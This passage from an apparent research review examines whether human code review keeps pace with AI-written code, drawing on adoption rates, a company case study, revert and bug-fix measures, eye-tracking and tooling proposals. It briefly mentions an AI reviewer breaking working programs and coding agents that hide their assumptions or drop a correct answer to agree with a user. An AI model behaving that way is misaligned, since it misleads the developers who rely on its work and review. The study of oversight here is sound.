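The adoption rate gives every suggestion equal weight. If a reviewer makes ten suggestions and the author accepts nine, all spelling corrections, its rate is 90%. A reviewer that makes ten suggestions and gets two security holes repaired has a rate of only 20%, but most teams would prefer it. Cynthia and colleagues found the highest resolution rate, 83.7%, among the few comments that had no explanation, and 89% of those comments concerned surface matters such as documentation, layout and names. Developers also accept more substantial comments. A model classified about 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex as concerning missing or faulty behaviour.

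A suggestion can also be useful even if the developer first rejects it. Sun and colleagues describe an exchange about a test for software that thins out a series of measurements. The tool suggested checking that the first and last times stayed exactly the same. An experienced developer pointed out that rounding would make this check fail. The tool then proposed allowing a difference of up to 0.02 seconds, and the developer added that version, which filled a real gap in the test.

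The opposite mistake, accepting a harmful suggestion, is harder to see in these data. GPT-5.5 broke some of Claude's working programs when it reviewed them. A busy developer might well accept such a rewrite, and the adoption rate would count it as a success. The adoption rate also doesn't measure recall, so a reviewer could have every suggestion adopted and still miss most of the bugs.

Following the code after the merge would reveal some of these failures. Meta and Vercel track reverts and incidents for whole changes that their systems let through, but not for individual review comments. None of the four adoption studies traced later bugs to the suggestions that developers had accepted or refused. Zhong and colleagues checked whether anyone undid a suggestion before the pull request merged, so a suggestion that caused a failure a month later would still count as adopted.

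## Whether human reviewers can keep up with model-written code

Adoption rates cover only the changes that someone commented on, and people approve many changes without writing anything. If Monperrus is right that reviewers can't keep up with coding agents, these silent approvals should increase as models write more code. The most detailed test of this so far comes from a company that set out to double its output.

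### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. He, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that AI's effect was somewhere between a 1.5-fold increase and the full 2.09-fold one.

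The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The last two columns of this table apply the reported shares to that growth, starting from 100 pull requests:

| | Share at first | Share by the end | Number at first | Number by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | – | – | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
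| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

The number of pull requests that human reviewers commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Pull requests with a written review comment account for only about 26 of the 210 extra pull requests. Silent approvals account for about 96, and changes that no person reviewed account for 88.

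A silent approval can follow a careful reading, and about half of all pull requests already received one before the company set its goal. On these figures, though, each reviewer had about 1.6 times as many changes to review, and the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. A reviewer working the same hours would have had little more than a third as much time for each line.

Reviewers did not review AI-authored code less closely than other code. After allowing for size, AI-authored changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think the delay comes from a shortage of reviewers' time.

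Full reviews have not returned to their earlier speed. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth used to take more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

### What reverts leave out

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but the measure has several weaknesses.

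It counts the reverts among each month's pull requests rather than tracking whether each change is later undone. Suppose developers merge 1,000 changes in March and 1,200 in April, and undo 2% of March's changes in April. Those 20 reverts make up only 1.7% of April's total, so when the number of changes grows quickly, this measure understates the share that developers undo. He and colleagues also found that AI-authored pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but this doesn't measure how often developers undo AI-authored changes.

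Developers also revert changes for reasons other than defects. *ReDef* (2025), which used reverts to build a collection of known defects, started with 6,257 candidates and kept 3,164. For most of the discarded candidates, the reason for the revert was not clear enough.

A developer who finds a small fault usually repairs it and leaves the rest of the change in place. At the company studied, bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They did find that developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-authored change. But developers were also more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, by nearly as much, which suggests that they were simply busier. This check misses repairs by colleagues and doesn't show whether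 a fix concerned the earlier change.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) made that connection more directly, using data from popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025. For each merged pull request, the researchers looked for a bug fix within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the fix repaired something the earlier change had introduced. In a sample that one of the researchers checked, 90% of the fixes Claude had identified were real.

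Agents' changes needed such a fix in 3.68% of cases, compared with 2.34% for people's changes. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or purpose of each change, and the agents are now old. Even so, a fault rate more than 50% higher would be easy to miss in a company's revert figures, because over 96% of agents' changes needed no identified fix.

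Agents do better on other measures. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs and generally found no significant difference between agents and people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's, but reverted commits by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than people's. An average across agents can therefore hide large differences between them.

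Some problems never lead to a revert or a quick fix. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) measures what share of the issues introduced by AI-written commits remains in the latest version of the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a figure of 22.7% for issues that code-checking tools can detect. Many of these are probably minor, but a team that measures quality by reverts won't see them accumulate.

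### How closely people read

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. People may still have read some of them, because the researchers counted a silent approval as no review. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person commented on 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's.

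People wrote about 43 ordinary review comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones, counting remarks as brief as "looks good". They also wrote instructions to agents, such as to fix a failing check, which made up a quarter of their comments on agent-written pull requests and under 2% on human-written ones. A person may give an instruction after a careful reading or only to have the agent run something again, so the number of human comments is a poor measure of oversight.

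Reviewers can also choose to leave fewer comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 57% of developers said they prioritise certain concerns within a pull request, 38% said they comment selectively, and 34% said they set aside more time for review. About 41% thought it would help to require authors to prepare a change before requesting human review.

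Practitioners describe themselves as strict with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that most of 239 respondents trusted it less at first, and that they were more likely to withhold approval when unsure. These self-reports fit poorly with the rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues recorded among people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files, each about 77 lines long. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

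Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for a complex 25-line passage. Many said they reviewed it more thoroughly, but the distance their eyes jumped between points hardly changed. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer, line-by-line reading. Participants may have spent the extra time thinking, or comparing the code with the prompt printed in the label, which 14 of them said they used.

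The experiment suggests that people don't automatically accept AI-written code without examining it when they have ten minutes for a short file and know their eye movements are being recorded. It doesn't reproduce the conditions of someone reviewing their twentieth change of the day. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but chose not to measure how many the participants found, so the study also can't show whether looking longer helped.

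### Starting from an automated review

Most pull requests at He and colleagues' company now receive an automated review, which a human reviewer may read before looking at the code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects the person's own review. They planted 48 issues, including logic errors and duplicated code, in 12 small Java and Python programs. Twenty-nine developers then produced 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions:

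- **Manual:** the developer started with no comments.
- **Automated:** the developer started with a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments.
- **Complete:** the developer started with a review that identified every planted issue. The researchers had written it themselves, but they presented it as automated to imitate a much better future tool.

| | Manual | Automated | Complete |
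|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time, average | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Different lines that the reviewers commented on, all together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review made the final reports longer without helping people find more of the planted issues. It identified 42% of those issues on average, so the developers added few to its list. They kept 89% of its points. Two other developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, and the additional ones GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. GPT-4 also missed serious faults, including a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

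The automated reviews saved no time, even when they were complete, because people had to read and check each comment. People took longer on average with the automated reviews, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that automated reviews slow people down.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers concentrated on the places the automated review pointed to, but the evidence for this is mixed. An average program had four planted issues. Developers who received the complete review reported about 5.6 issues beyond those four. Those who worked alone found about two of the four and reported roughly 5.7 others, so a correct list of issues didn't stop people from looking for more.

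The automated review had a clearer effect on where developers commented. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines under all three conditions, but developers working alone chose more varied places to comment on. Two people who start from the same automated review may therefore duplicate each other's work. Tufano and colleagues recommend, but did not test, showing the automated review only after the person has finished. This should keep the two reviews more independent but would not save time.

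With 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. GPT-4 is also far behind current automated reviewers, though the complete condition partly makes up for that by showing that people will accept a correct review. No condition used a deliberately misleading review, so the experiment didn't test whether people would also accept a bad one.

### Tools for directing attention

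If reviewers can't read everything closely, they need to know where to look. Heander and colleagues asked developers to design tools for changes that span several files. Seventeen people took part in the first workshop, most of them with more than six years' experience, and seven returned for a second.

The developers found it hard to judge such changes because agents don't present the alternatives they considered or the assumptions they made. An agent may also use the wrong version of a software library, producing code that looks correct but fails. When challenged, it may abandon a confident answer and agree with the user.

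In Heander and colleagues' analysis of these difficulties, broken code came up most often (13 times), followed by misunderstood intent (eight). They focused on trust instead, partly because participants considered it the most dangerous problem and partly because they thought the other two were better addressed while the agent writes the code. The second reason is debatable, since finding broken code and misunderstood requests is much of a reviewer's job.

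The participants proposed working through a change at three levels:

1. **Overview:** diagrams show which parts of the system the change affects, and a guided tour explains the agent's choices. Another view shows how much computation the agent spent on each part.
2. **Files:** the tool marks files and lines as riskier if people have rarely changed them. A second model judges the code and marks possible problems with red, yellow or green lights. A "security cage" limits what the agent can do on the reviewer's computer.
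3. **Chunks:** the tool divides the change into the smallest groups of edits that work on their own, and links each to the relevant part of the request.

For example, an agent might add the warehouse function and also rename a product field in nine other files. The function would be one chunk and the renaming another, so a reviewer could approve the renaming and send the function back.

Heander and colleagues built a prototype with all of these main features and showed an animated demonstration of it in a survey. They received 97 responses, discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models, and kept 43. About a third of the remaining respondents had attended an earlier workshop. On a five-point scale, the 43 respondents rated the overview 3.50, the file level 3.69 and the chunks 3.91, and 63% expected the tool to reduce review effort. Several doubted that the security cage belonged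 in a review tool.

Nobody used the prototype to review a real change, so there is no evidence that any of the designs helps people find faults or save time. The measure of risk relies on a file's history, so it is least useful for new files, which make up much of what agents write. The judging model could also lead different reviewers to focus on the same parts of the code, as GPT-4's comments did in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

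Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a simpler warning sign, the number of commits. Among merged agent pull requests in the same project, one with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A tool could send pull requests with many commits to a human reviewer, but the researchers did not test whether closer review would have prevented the need for fixes.

A team could also check how well people understand a sample of changes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose this for AI laboratories in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, after finding that human review comments per line of code had fallen in leading open-source AI projects. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that work would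 stop until they could.

Sampling would miss faults in the changes the auditors don't choose, but it would give people a reason to understand their work, because any of it might be audited. It would also test their understanding directly, which approvals and comment counts can't do.
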